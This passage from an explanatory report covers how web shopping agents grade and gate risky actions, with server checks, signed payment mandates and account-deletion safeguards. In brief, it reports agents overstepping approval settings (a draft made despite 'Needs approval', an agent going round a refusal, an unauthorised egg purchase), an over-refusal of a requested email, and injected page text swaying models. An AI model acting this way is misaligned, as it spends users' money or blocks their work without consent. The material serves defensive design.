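### Different models give different answers

Unlike a declared tier, an inferred tier depends on which model infers it. Li and colleagues' three models, for example, often disagreed about tools with vague descriptions.

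Guardrail models can disagree even more sharply about what to block. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026) compares seven of them on safe actions from recorded agent runs. Of 321 safe actions whose records carried a particular marker, Claude Haiku 4.5 blocked 239, while the other six models blocked between 12 (Claude Opus 4.8) and 36. Haiku blocked only two of 547 safe actions without the marker, so it was apparently reacting to something other than danger.

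This makes an agent's behaviour hard for a shop to predict. If an agent's provider switches to a cheaper guardrail model, customers may have to start approving harmless steps, even though nothing on the shop's site has changed. The shop's developer can test the site with today's popular models, but can't know which ones customers will use next year.

People with help from AI don't always reach the same rating either. In a review, Sufi rated 148 tools, mostly by approving an AI model's suggestions. Only 75 of these ratings matched the draft list, which Waghmare and Sufi had also prepared with AI assistance. Sixty-seven were higher and six were lower.

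The sample included every tool the draft had placed in the two classes between read-only and hard to reverse, so it probably contained more borderline cases than usual. Some disagreements were about assumptions, such as whether an outsider might already have seen a change. Others came from mistakes. For example, the AI model suggested the read-only class for a browser search tool because it had overlooked an option to save the results to a file.

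The same model can also perform differently from one attempt to the next. Gao (2026), in *A Design System for Agent-Friendly Interfaces*, had agents try various interface components three times each. With many components, the agent succeeded on only one or two of the three attempts. Gao measured whether agents could complete a task, not how they graded its risk, but if risk grades varied in the same way, an agent might ask the user to approve an order on Monday and place an identical one on Tuesday without asking.

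### What happens when a site states more

There is some experimental evidence that agents do better when a shop gives them facts in a form that software can read. Elnaffar and Rashidi (2026), in *Designing Agent-Ready Websites for AI Web Agents*, built two versions of an online shop with the same products, prices, stock and checkout steps. The ordinary version kept its product data inside scripts. The other also offered the data in separate files and labelled more of its buttons and fields in the code. It backed product claims with evidence and included dates showing when information was valid.

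Agents using GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 Fast tried five tasks ten times on each version, for a total of 300 runs. Two annotators judged the results:

| Version of the shop | Full success | Partial success | Failure | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74 of 150 | 43 | 33 | 9.31 |
| Agent-ready | 134 of 150 | 3 | 13 | 6.49 |

The success rate rose most in two tasks, from 23.3% to 100% and from 16.7% to 93.3%. In these tasks, agents on the ordinary site often failed to extract all the product details or complete a comparison. The improvement was smaller in the remaining tasks, and in two of them it could have been due to chance.

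This experiment measured task success, not safety. The agent-ready shop didn't publish risk tiers, and nobody counted dangerous actions or missed confirmations. The researchers also changed several features at once, so the results don't show which one helped. The experiment does suggest that agents lose information when they have to reconstruct it from a page designed for people. Agents would probably find a shop's cancellation window easier to use as a labelled field than as a sentence in the terms of sale, but that would need a separate test.

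Gao found a similar effect on a smaller scale. A medium-strength model completed 91% of tasks on components built with plain HTML, but 68.3% to 86.7% on versions built with eight popular libraries. Many failures involved choices that appeared only after a click, or controls whose purpose or current state was unclear from the code. In one series of repairs, correcting the descriptions of controls raised success from 43% to 67%, and exposing the available choices and current state raised it to 90%.

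Changes to colours and layout made almost no difference to agents that read the page's structure. So such an agent may learn very little from a large red Delete button that a human visitor would take as a warning, unless the code also describes what the button does.

Extra declarations don't correct an agent's poor reasoning. In Elnaffar and Rashidi's experiment, agents sometimes chose the wrong product even when the information was available and clearly labelled. An agent could similarly read a correct risk tier and still place the wrong order.

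### What inference does better

The main advantage of inference is that it works on sites that don't declare risk tiers. A user who wants to buy a lamp from a small shop can't wait for its owner to write a manifest, so any practical agent needs some ability to judge how risky an unfamiliar button is.

An inferred tier can also reflect the user's situation. An order for forty lamps may be routine for someone furnishing a hotel but a serious mistake for a student who asked for one. The shop's server can check the price and quantity, but it doesn't have the user's conversation with the agent. A guardrail with access to that conversation can detect that the cart contains a black lamp when the user asked for a white one.

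WebGuard doesn't test this advantage. Its instructions tell the model to judge only the proposed action and ignore the risk of the overall task. That makes sense for measuring how well a model predicts what a button does, but it limits the test to a question on which the site has better information. In *OSGuard*, the guardrail receives the user's instruction, and part of its job is to identify harmless actions that are unrelated to the task. A declared tier can't identify these actions, because the same product search may be relevant for one user and pointless for another.

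An inferred tier also doesn't depend on the shop, which matters if the shop has a reason to make an operation look safer than it is.

Agents can get better at inferring tiers without any work by websites. Fine-tuning on fewer than 2,000 examples made a small model much better at spotting HIGH actions, and the leading models in *AURA-Eval* acted unsafely far less often than the general open-weight ones. But a newer model isn't always safer. *RAIL Guard* (2026) reports that GPT-5.3 made unsafe tool calls in 16.8% of cases, compared with 8.0% for GPT-5.2, even though GPT-5.3 produced less unsafe text. An agent provider therefore has to test each new model's actions, not just its text, before relying on its judgement.

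Better models also won't solve the problem of the two identical checkout buttons. An agent provider could record what each shop's button did last time and share the record with all its agents, so they wouldn't have to guess. But the record would be an unofficial manifest, and the provider would learn that a shop had changed its checkout only after an agent had pressed the button.

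## What the agent does at each tier

A tier has no effect until software acts on it, whether the shop declared the tier or a guardrail model inferred it. The part of the agent runtime that acts on it is the gate. When the model proposes a call, the runtime holds it back, looks up the operation's tier in a table and applies the treatment listed there. For the household shop, the whole gate could be this short:

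```python
treatment = {
    "none":     "run",
    "low":      "run and log",
    "medium":   "run and log",
    "high":     "ask the user",
    "critical": "hand over to the user",
}

def gate(operation):
    if operation.name in forbidden:
        return "refuse"
    return treatment.get(operation.tier, "hand over to the user")
```

If an operation has no tier, the agent refers it to the user, in line with the sample manifest, which treats a missing tier as critical. A real gate would also apply the manifest's `ask_first` field whenever it is stricter than the table.

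### The five treatments

The agent runs the product search without extra steps. It also reads the order history and adds items to the cart, but for these actions the runtime records the operation, the values, the time and the result. The runtime also tells the user about the change to the cart. Cloudscape's *User authorized actions* (2025), an Amazon Web Services guide for designers, suggests placing a "Revert changes" option next to completed actions where possible. A log helps only if someone reads it while the action can still be undone.

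When the agent tries to place an order, the runtime suspends the call and asks the user to approve it. The runtime should fill in the approval prompt from the call itself, not the model's description of it, since the model may be mistaken or influenced by an injected instruction. The approval should cover only the values the user saw. If the price rises from $40 to $48 before the order goes through, the runtime has to ask again.

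The runtime also has to enforce a user's refusal. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it still respected the boundary. Similarly, if the user declines an order, a shopping agent might open the checkout page and click through it. The refusal therefore has to cover every way of placing that order. The runtime can easily apply it to named operations, but to apply it to a click, the runtime must first work out that the button places the same order.

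To delete the account, the agent opens the right page and stops, and the user logs in again and presses the button. The password never passes through the model, and the user sees any warnings on the page, which the agent would skip if it called the site directly. The drawback is that the deletion has to wait until the user is available.

The agent refuses actions that the user, the agent's provider or the site has ruled out, whatever their tier. For example, a parent might forbid an agent to post reviews, even mild ones.

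Elegant Themes' *Approvals and Risk Levels in the Divi AI Agent* describes an approval system in use in an agent that edits websites. The company tags each action Safe, Moderate or Destructive. Safe actions run without approval, Destructive ones always wait for it, and Moderate ones run unless the developers built that particular action to require approval. Users can't change the tags or the approval rules. If they reject an action, the agent skips it and continues with the rest of the request.

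Most edits to a page are Moderate, so the agent makes them immediately. They don't become permanent until the agent saves the page, and because saving is Destructive, the agent asks the user first. One prompt can therefore cover a long series of edits. Similarly, the agent can add and remove items in a shopping cart freely, and the user needs to check only the final order.

### Why the model shouldn't do the lookup

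A gate that looks up each action in a table is more reliable than an instruction telling the model to ask before doing anything risky. Models often take actions they have recognised as risky, and a web page can contain text meant to persuade the model that the user has already agreed. The lookup doesn't use the page's text, so that text can't change its result.

Current products mix the two approaches. According to the technology news site 9to5Google, Chrome's agent checks addresses against a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks, and asks the user before opening one. For purchases and messages, the agent "will try to pause", a weaker promise. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* warns that the agent may complete a purchase without the user's permission.

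Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They set a permission in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", but Claude still created an email draft without asking. When they asked why, it claimed to have inferred permission from their request. A draft does little harm, but the user could prevent this behaviour only by disabling the tool altogether. ChatGPT, by contrast, refused an email that the user had requested, apparently because its model-based checks found that it resembled a prompt injection.

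ChatGPT's arrangement suggests that when a gate is combined with a guardrail model, the model should be able to make a treatment stricter but never looser. For example, if the user asked for a white lamp and the cart contains a black one, the guardrail can change "run and log" to "ask". This rule uses the guardrail's information about the user's request without letting a manipulated model approve its own purchase.

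The drawback of this rule is that a guardrail can add questions but never remove them. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and found twelve with deterministic enforcement, meaning that ordinary code or the user decides, not a model. Only five of those also limited the work of setting permissions. A developer needs some idea of how useful each question is before adding it.

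### When a question is worth asking

The comparison that favoured a cautious default for unlabelled operations also works when the tier is known. Let $p$ now be the chance that the user doesn't want the action, $L$ the expected loss if it runs anyway, and $c$ the cost of asking, mostly in time and attention. Asking is worthwhile if

$$pL > c.$$

The loss depends on whether the user can undo the action. If they can do so with probability $q$ at a cost $u$, and otherwise suffer the full harm $H$, then

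$$L = (1-q)H + qu.$$

The figures below are invented for illustration. In them, 2% of proposed actions are unwanted, and each question takes 45 seconds of the user's time, which costs 25 cents at $20 an hour.

| Action | $H$ | $q$ | $u$ | $L$ | $pL$ | Worth asking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order an $80 lamp with easy returns | $80 | 0.9 | $2 | $9.80 | $0.20 | No |
| Buy a $400 non-refundable ticket | $400 | 0 | – | $400 | $8 | Yes |
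| Delete an account worth $2,000 to its owner | $2,000 | 0 | – | $2,000 | $40 | Yes |

The agent can buy the lamp without asking mainly because the lamp is easy to return. Otherwise, the expected loss would be $1.60, well above the threshold for asking. With easy returns, asking would become worthwhile at a price of about $107.

The lamp is so close to the threshold that raising $p$ from 2% to 3%, which makes $pL$ 29 cents, reverses the answer. Nobody knows $p$ that precisely for a single order, so the rule is more useful for choosing the treatments in the gate's table than for calculating an answer before every call.

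It also shows where a scale requires confirmation too often, as Muñoz Gamarra's does for a booking hold. If an unwanted hold expires at no cost, $L$ is close to zero and asking the user is hardly ever worthwhile. Asking could still be justified if the hold requires a passport number or blocks a seat that someone else wants.

### Consent to spend

By this test, the agent doesn't need to ask before buying the $80 lamp, yet AICP's samples and AgentManifest's rules would both require the user's approval. They may simply use a lower threshold, but the calculation also omits a reason to ask. Expected loss measures how much worse off the user is after a mistake, not whether the user agreed to the purchase. Someone who takes a friend's bank card and buys that friend a good lamp has still spent the friend's money without permission.

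AARP, the American organisation for older people, recounts an early case in which Operator, a browser agent that OpenAI has since retired, "went rogue" and spent $31 on a dozen eggs for a Washington Post columnist. Refunding this small sum wouldn't have addressed the complaint that the agent had bought something without authority.

A user can also consent to a purchase in advance. Writing "order the white lamp if it costs less than $50" gives that consent, but a request to "find me a white lamp" does not. So the gate can require confirmation whenever $pL > c$, and also whenever no instruction or standing permission from the user covers the payment.

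OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers who build agents on its models, is stricter and lists financial transactions among the actions the user must confirm immediately beforehand. The user's original request can pre-approve a login or a file upload, but not a payment. One argument for asking again is that the user didn't know the seller, the delivery charge or the final price when they wrote the request. But if they set limits on all of these, asking again protects them only against the agent's errors, which the calculation already covers. For cheap, returnable goods, limits set in advance seem enough for the user, although a payment provider may want its own proof of approval.

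### What browser agents do now

OpenAI's guide and Google's help page both sort actions by treatment, but their lists differ:

| Action | OpenAI, guide for developers | Google, auto browse in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for something | Confirm each time | User takes over |
| Send a message | Confirm each time | Confirm |
| Delete data | Confirm each time | Confirm, as a change to the user's data |
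| Log in | Approval in the original request can be enough | Permission before using saved passwords |
| Create an account | Not listed | User takes over |
| Change a password | User takes over for the final step | Not listed |
| Get past a browser's security warning | User takes over | Not listed |

In January, 9to5Google (2026) reported that users of Google's auto browse had to press the "buy" or "post" button themselves. Google is more cautious, saying that its agent "may" hand a payment over to the user and "aims to" ask before changing data.

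Neither list sets stricter rules for deleting an account than for deleting a file. If Google's agent treats account deletion as an ordinary change to the user's data, it will have the user complete a five-dollar payment but only ask for confirmation before erasing ten years of order history. The shop could correct this by declaring account deletion critical, as long as the runtime applied that tier on top of its own list.

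The same OpenAI guide allows an agent to accept a website's "are you sure?" warning if the user's original request explicitly permits it. A shop therefore can't rely on such a warning to make the agent check with the user. The guide also treats typing sensitive data into a form as sending it, so the agent has to ask before it fills in the field. This is sensible because a page's scripts can read a field before anyone presses "submit".

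ChatGPT's own browser separates access to a site from approval of an action. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* lists three settings for new sites: ask every time, let ChatGPT review the address, or allow everything. Whatever the setting, ChatGPT is designed to ask before it confirms a booking or makes a payment. Users type their passwords into a secure form that the model can't read.

ChatGPT's desktop app can also call tools that a site declares through WebMCP. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* says ChatGPT asks the user before making purchases, deleting data, sending messages, changing account permissions or sharing personal information. Nothing on the site or in a tool can authorise these actions on the user's behalf, so a shop shouldn't be able to stop ChatGPT from asking by marking its order tool as harmless. The same rule suits a guardrail model, which should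 be able to add a confirmation but not remove one.

Anthropic leaves more to the user's choice of mode. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, Claude pauses before every action in manual mode. *Get started with Claude in Chrome* describes an automatic mode, in which Claude reviews its own actions and pauses when one needs approval. The side panel starts in this mode. Some fixed rules depend on the site. *Using Claude in Chrome Safely* lists blocked categories, such as adult content, and says that Claude asks before accessing financial sites. Anthropic requires approval for every action on certain sites.

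Site-based rules are easy to enforce but coarse. They treat a bank's opening-hours page the same as its transfer form, and they give no special treatment to an ordinary shop's account deletion page. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas* describes another such rule, under which the Atlas browser's agent pauses on sites such as those of financial institutions to make sure the user is watching.

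Current documents seem to describe outright refusals less often than earlier ones. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* described refusals of high-risk tasks, and AARP reports that OpenAI trained ChatGPT's later agent mode to refuse bank transfers. OpenAI has withdrawn both Operator and the later agent mode, and its current guide to the cloud browser says only that ChatGPT "may restrict an action".

### How people respond to repeated questions

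All these confirmations assume that the user reads them. The main threat to that assumption is approval fatigue, Anthropic's term in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* for when people who approve many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The best measurements come from programming. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. This figure alone doesn't show that users are careless, because a perfectly attentive user would approve 98% if 2% of proposed actions were unwanted.

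A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study, who weren't told what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

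Anthropic's classifier, a model that reviews each command, blocked 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 that a person had approved, while people blocked only six that it had allowed. Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most prompts with the classifier, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic doesn't say how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in the experiment, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

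Even with these reservations, the result weakens the case for the rule that a model should never loosen a treatment. If people approve nearly everything, removing a question may reduce safety only slightly, and a good classifier may improve it. The argument is strongest for coding, where an agent can run hundreds of different commands in a day and nobody has declared a tier for them. A household shop, by contrast, has only eight operations. With a well-chosen table, the user is asked one question on a typical visit, about the order, and so has much less reason to become careless. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, and its classifier works alongside fixed prohibitions, such as one on sending secrets to outsiders.

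The asking rule can take inattention into account. If the user stops only a share $d$ of the unwanted actions they are asked about, a question is worthwhile if

$$dpL > c.$$

After fifty prompts, $d = 0.05$, so asking about the $400 ticket is worth 40 cents instead of $8, barely more than the 25 cents it costs to ask. Asking about every item in the cart could therefore weaken the protection on the one purchase that matters.

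In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" to dismiss approval prompts, and only three read the prompts carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that inadequate user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases, the agent had approval to run everything without asking. In 31 cases, some of them among the 80, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action.

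### What to put in the question

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that several products ask only "Allow this action?", which leaves the user to guess what they are approving. The shop's sample manifest already lists what the user must see before an order, and a useful prompt would also show the time left to cancel. Cloudscape recommends identifying exactly what the action will affect, saying whether the user can reverse it, and labelling the button with the action, such as "Delete" instead of "OK".

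*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such details help by dividing 80 volunteers among four versions of an approval screen. Each person judged twelve requests from an agent, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
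| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact values as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with their combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In this test, the exact values included which file the agent would send and to whom. These details helped, but many requests were dangerous only because of something the agent had done earlier. For example, an agent might send an approved auditor a file it had built from private records when the user had allowed it to send only totals. The last screen showed where the file's contents came from but left the user to decide whether that was acceptable.

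The shop's hijacked delivery address is the same kind of problem. A user in a hurry may accept the prompt "Send to 12 Mill Road" even though it shows the exact address. The prompt "Send to 12 Mill Road, an address the agent added today" connects the order to the earlier change.

With only 20 people per screen, the results are imprecise. The combined statement seemed to do better than the log, but after adjustment the difference could have been from 19.7 points in its favour to 3.8 points against it. When a danger depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen. Half the requests were unsafe, far more than a shopper would normally see, so people may be less alert in ordinary use.

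The combined statement took 16.9 seconds longer than the short description, or about 9 cents at $20 an hour, and prevented about 31 more approvals per hundred unsafe requests. It is therefore worth the extra time once $pL$ exceeds about 30 cents. The ticket and the account meet that threshold, but the $80 lamp does not, and a line with its price and address would be enough. The true threshold is somewhat higher, because people also rejected more legitimate requests when shown the combined statement.

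### Fewer questions through batches and limits

OpenAI advises developers to combine risky actions into one question if they are imminent and clearly defined, but to leave out vague future steps. If the agent is about to correct the address and place an order, one screen can show both, and the user is more likely to notice that they are connected. "Buy whatever else the room needs" shouldn't be on that screen, because nobody yet knows what it would cost.

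People engage more with whole plans than with individual permission requests. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual requests, although many of the plan rejections may be about how users want the work done rather than about danger. Approving a plan can't replace the check on the final order, because the price or address may change afterward.

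With a standing permission, an agent can act without asking the user each time, and how safe this is depends on the permission's limits. Claude in Chrome lets users always allow actions on a site. At the household shop, a permission that broad could cover both searching for lamps and deleting the account, unless another safeguard intervened. A narrower permission might let the agent place orders of up to $50, to the home address, within a monthly budget.

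People seem willing to use narrower permissions when the software offers them. In *Options, Not Clicks*, participants using the study's own system granted limited-scope permissions 46.3% of the time, about 3.5 times as often as with the ordinary prompts. Some wrote prohibitions, such as a rule against opening files outside one folder, and others listed what they would allow, such as emails to addresses at one company. The study covered files, command lines and messages, so its results may not carry over to shopping. Both kinds of rule suit a shopping site, though, where a user could write "never change my address" or "only order lamp bulbs".

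Users also need a way to withdraw a permission. Michael and Roesner found that only six of the 21 proposed systems clearly let users change or revoke permissions. They also found no way to revoke an old session's access to a folder from within Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent. A permission to spend should therefore have an end date as well as a limit, so that it expires even if the user forgets about it.

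## How the website enforces the tier: payment and account deletion

The gate, the approval prompt and the spending limits run in the agent's software, which the shop doesn't control. A careless agent might never read the manifest, and a malicious one could read it and place the order anyway. If the shop's server accepts every well-formed order, grading the operation "high" won't stop either agent. The server has to check each request itself and refuse any that fails.

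The proposals for manifests acknowledge that stating a policy does not enforce it. Muñoz Gamarra writes that "Policies are not enforcement" and treats the headers in which an agent names itself only as signals, since any program can send them. The A2WF Community Group's *Agent-to-Web Framework (A2WF)* relies mainly on voluntary compliance, but suggests that sites also enforce request limits on the server and answer misbehaving agents with a 403 response, the HTTP code for a refusal.

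### What the server checks

Jernalczyk gives servers six duties in AgentManifest but doesn't explain them. For an order at the household shop, they could work like this:

| Duty | What the server does when an order arrives |
|---|---|
| Authorisation | Checks that the user gave this agent permission to place orders, and that the cart is the user's own |
| Consent | Looks for evidence that the user approved this order, and not just orders in general |
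| Validation | Takes the price from its own records, rejects a quantity of minus one and applies the $500 limit |
| Replay protection | Refuses an old request that someone has copied and sent again |
| Duplicate control | Recognises an honest retry and doesn't charge for it |
| Policy checks | Applies the shop's other rules, such as a limit on orders per hour |

The draft requires servers to do all this "outside prompt text", which means in ordinary code and not through instructions to a model.

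Consent is the hardest to check, because the user gives it in the agent's window, where the shop can't see it. A confirmation field in the order request doesn't prove consent, because the agent can fill it in itself. The shop can instead ask the user directly (for example, by text message), rely on the user's bank to ask, or require a digitally signed approval.

### From a draft order to a charge

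Muñoz Gamarra's sample travel site has one operation for holding a booking and another for buying it. The household shop can divide its checkout in the same way:

1. The agent sends the cart. The server creates a draft order, sets the lamp aside for 30 minutes and fixes the price. It charges nothing, and the draft expires if nobody acts on it.
2. The server returns a summary with the lamp, the total of $46 including delivery, the address and the time at which the draft expires.
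3. The user approves that draft, from that shop, for $46.
4. The agent sends the approval back. The server compares it with the draft and refuses if the price, items or address have changed.
5. The server charges the card and returns a receipt.

With this split, the agent can do the slow work unattended and needs the user only for step 3. But each draft reserves a lamp that other customers then can't buy. If twenty agents each hold one just in case, the shop may appear sold out, so it should keep holds short and limit the number per account.

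If the connection drops at step 5, a retry may charge the card twice. The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique code that the agent sends with the request and repeats with every retry. Muñoz Gamarra considers such keys mandatory for high-risk and critical actions. The server's part is short:

```python
def place_order(key, draft, approval):
    with lock(key):
        if key in results:
            return results[key]
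        check(draft, approval)
        results[key] = charge(draft, key)
        return results[key]
```

On the first request, the server charges the card and stores the result under the key. On a retry, it finds the stored result and returns the same receipt. If two requests arrive at once, the lock makes the second one wait. The server also passes the key to its payment company, in case the server crashes after the charge but before storing the result.

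A key prevents a duplicate charge only if the agent reuses it when retrying. If the runtime generates a new key for every attempt, the server treats a retry as a second order and charges for both. Creating one key per approval is safer, and using the draft order's number as the key is safest, because the shop can then refuse to sell the same draft twice. A user who wants a second lamp approves a second draft.

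### Cancellations, refunds and chargebacks

The easiest way to undo the purchase is to cancel before the warehouse packs the order. With a card payment, the shop can reserve the money first and collect it later. If the user cancels before the shop collects the money, the shop releases the reservation and no refund is needed. After dispatch, the user has to return the lamp and wait for a refund.

If the shop refuses a refund, the customer can ask their bank for a chargeback, which takes the money back from the shop. The law firm Ashurst expects agents' mistakes to cause more refunds and chargebacks in the near term.

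Agents can also make it harder for a shop to win a dispute. Under one Visa rule, a merchant can win if the same device or internet address appeared in two of the customer's earlier transactions, made 120 to 365 days before. Many shopping agents run in cloud browsers, so the shop sees a data centre's address instead of the customer's. According to The Paypers' *Sardine launches Know Your Human protocol for AI agents*, a chargeback that blames an agent can also count twice against a merchant, as a fraud report and as a dispute. This argument comes from Sardine, which sells a way to recover the missing data and so has reason to stress the problem.

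A chargeback moves the loss from the customer to the shop without undoing it. The shop therefore shouldn't treat a possible chargeback as a way to reverse the payment when it assigns a risk tier to its payment operation.

### Signed approvals in Google's payment protocol

Both the shop and the bank would have better evidence if the user's approval were sent with the payment. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) does this with mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user has authorised. Anyone with the signer's public key can check who signed a mandate and whether it has changed since.

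The current version of AP2 is 0.2, which Google released while donating the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association known for its work on passkeys. The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* notes that this is still a pre-release version. According to the FIDO Alliance, a working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa is now writing specifications for purchases by agents, with AP2 as part of its starting point. Older accounts, such as IBM's *AI gets a wallet*, describe "intent" and "cart" mandates, which roughly match the current "open" and "closed" mandates.

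AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses two mandates for each purchase. The Checkout Mandate shows the shop that the agent may buy these items on these terms. The Payment Mandate shows the card's provider and the payment processor that the agent may pay for them. According to AP2's *Payment Mandate*, this second mandate contains the payee, the final amount, the card and a hash of the checkout. The hash is a short code computed from the checkout, and any change to the checkout changes the code, so an agent can't use the approval for one cart to pay for another.

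When the user is present, a purchase works as follows:

1. The shop signs the checkout, which fixes its terms, and sends it to the agent.
2. A "trusted surface" shows the checkout to the user and obtains the signature. This screen must run without a language model, so that no model can misdescribe the purchase.
3. The card's provider checks the Payment Mandate and releases a payment credential to the agent.
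4. The shop checks the Checkout Mandate and collects the money.
5. The shop and the payment processor return signed receipts, which can later serve as evidence in a dispute.

AP2 treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker, so ordinary code must carry out every check. The shop's checks are set out in the *AP2 Mandates Extension* to the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a set of rules for checkouts between agents and shops. Once both parties have agreed to use mandates, the shop must refuse a purchase that lacks one, and neither party may fall back on an unprotected checkout. The shop also compares the mandate with the current checkout's identifier, totals and items. That list doesn't include the delivery address, so the household shop should compare it too. Otherwise, the agent could still redirect the lamp after the user has signed.

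AP2 also has a mode that lets an agent make a purchase while the user is asleep. The user signs open mandates, which set limits on the purchase instead of specifying the final one. In the specification's example, the limits are $200, one shop and one hour, and the agent spends $199. The agent signs the final purchase with its own key, and the verifiers check that the purchase is within the limits the user signed.

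This mode depends on someone counting how many times the agent presents an open mandate. The specification forbids the agent to present one again unless the previous attempt was rejected, but it makes the agent responsible for following that rule, even though the agent is the only party it treats as untrusted. The card's provider is better placed to keep count because it handles the card's payments at every shop.

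The draft is also inconsistent about units. It counts payment amounts in cents and defines the upper limit for a single payment as a whole number of cents, but one example gives that limit as 100.50. The example of a total budget is 1000.00, with a currency but no indication of whether the amount is in cents. One program could read that as $1,000 and another as $10, so developers should test the limits before using them with a real card.

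UCP lets a trusted platform sign with its own key instead of the user's once the user has agreed. The shop then has proof that the platform reported the user's consent, which is weaker evidence than a signature made with a key in the user's wallet.

Other payment companies are working on similar schemes. American Express published a framework on 13 October in which the customer approves limits such as the merchant and the budget before the agent receives a payment credential. The framework had no live integrations at the time. American Express also plans to protect cardholders against agents' errors, but ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) reports that the protection may exclude requests nobody can verify, such as one for the "best" lamp. EMVCo, which manages the specifications for card payments, is developing a way to tell merchants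 and banks what the customer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

Cashfree, an Indian payments company, has a simpler design. Its checkout offers WebMCP tools that let an agent read an order, list payment methods and check the payment's status, but not alter the order. The customer then approves the payment and completes the authentication. The shop needs no signed mandate from the agent, but the customer must be present for the purchase. CiOL's *Cashfree Brings WebMCP To Checkout As AI Agent Payments Go Live* (2026) gives 6 November as the date for the first live transactions.

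### Strong customer authentication in the EU

In the EU, a payment may require proof of identity whatever tier the shop has chosen. Under strong customer authentication, the payer must provide at least two independent elements from three categories: something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone) and something they are (such as a fingerprint). Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* explains that the payer must also know the amount and the payee. For online payments, the technical standards tie the authentication code to both, so a code for €46 doesn't authorise a payment of €64.

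Agents' payments get no special treatment and remain under PSD2, the EU's current payment services directive, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. Chambers' *EBA Q&A Clarifies Strong Customer Authentication Requirements in Open Banking Solutions* summarises the European Banking Authority's position that strong customer authentication is required every time someone initiates a payment, even if the user has already authenticated to look at their account.

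When the user is awake, the agent can prepare the order and the user can confirm the payment in their banking app. Overnight purchases are harder, because the user can't know the final amount when they set the limits. Solicitors Journal lists possible solutions such as authenticating once when the user sets up the agent, or adding the shop to a list of trusted payees. Whether they are enough will depend on how well each design meets the requirements in substance. A signed open mandate is good evidence of what the user wanted, but it isn't settled whether it can replace authentication for the purchase that follows.

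A merchant-initiated transaction (MIT) is a charge that the merchant starts under an earlier agreement, such as a subscription, and it doesn't need fresh authentication each time. In *An agent’s purchase is not an MIT*, Berryman (2026) concludes from the Council's first-reading text that the EU's planned Payment Services Regulation would not let companies classify a purchase this way when an agent makes it at the customer's request. Charges under a standing mandate to the merchant itself would still qualify. For example, the user could authorise the shop to send and charge for bulbs every three months, though Ashurst notes that setting up such a mandate also requires strong authentication.

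A speaker quoted in The Paypers' *What PSD3 and PSR change for fraud prevention* (2026) expected the new regulation to be ratified in November or December 2026 and to apply 21 months later, which would be August or September 2028.

### Deleting an account

No bank takes part in an account deletion, so the shop's server has to make every check itself. Muñoz Gamarra's sample entry for cancelling an account describes no way back, but the shop could add one:

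1. The user logs in again. The server checks the time of the last login and refuses the request if it was more than five minutes ago, so an agent with a session from this morning can't continue.
2. The server lists what the user will lose, such as an open order, a $30 voucher and ten years of receipts. It also lists what the shop will keep, such as invoices that tax law requires.
3. The server offers a copy of the data. It should send the copy to the user and not to the agent, because the file puts everything private about the account in one place.
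4. The user confirms, and the server schedules the erasure for 30 days later. It closes the account to new orders and emails the user a link for cancelling the deletion.
5. If nobody cancels, the server erases the data.

If the agent, or someone who has taken over the account, recently changed the email address, the warning will go to the wrong inbox, so the shop should also send it to the previous address.

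Logging in also shouldn't cancel the deletion by itself. Otherwise, an agent that logs in to compare lamp prices could restore an account the user wanted deleted. The user should have to choose "keep my account".

With a grace period, repeating a deletion request is no longer harmless. Suppose the agent's first request is delayed on the network, a retry succeeds and the user then cancels the deletion. When the delayed request arrives, it schedules the deletion again. The server needs an idempotency key here too, to recognise the late request as one it has already handled.

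Large services have used grace periods of about this length. Facebook has given users 30 days to cancel a deletion and has allowed itself up to 90 days to remove everything from its systems. Microsoft has let users choose a grace period of 30 or 60 days. These periods can change, so an agent should check the site for the current one rather than rely on its training.

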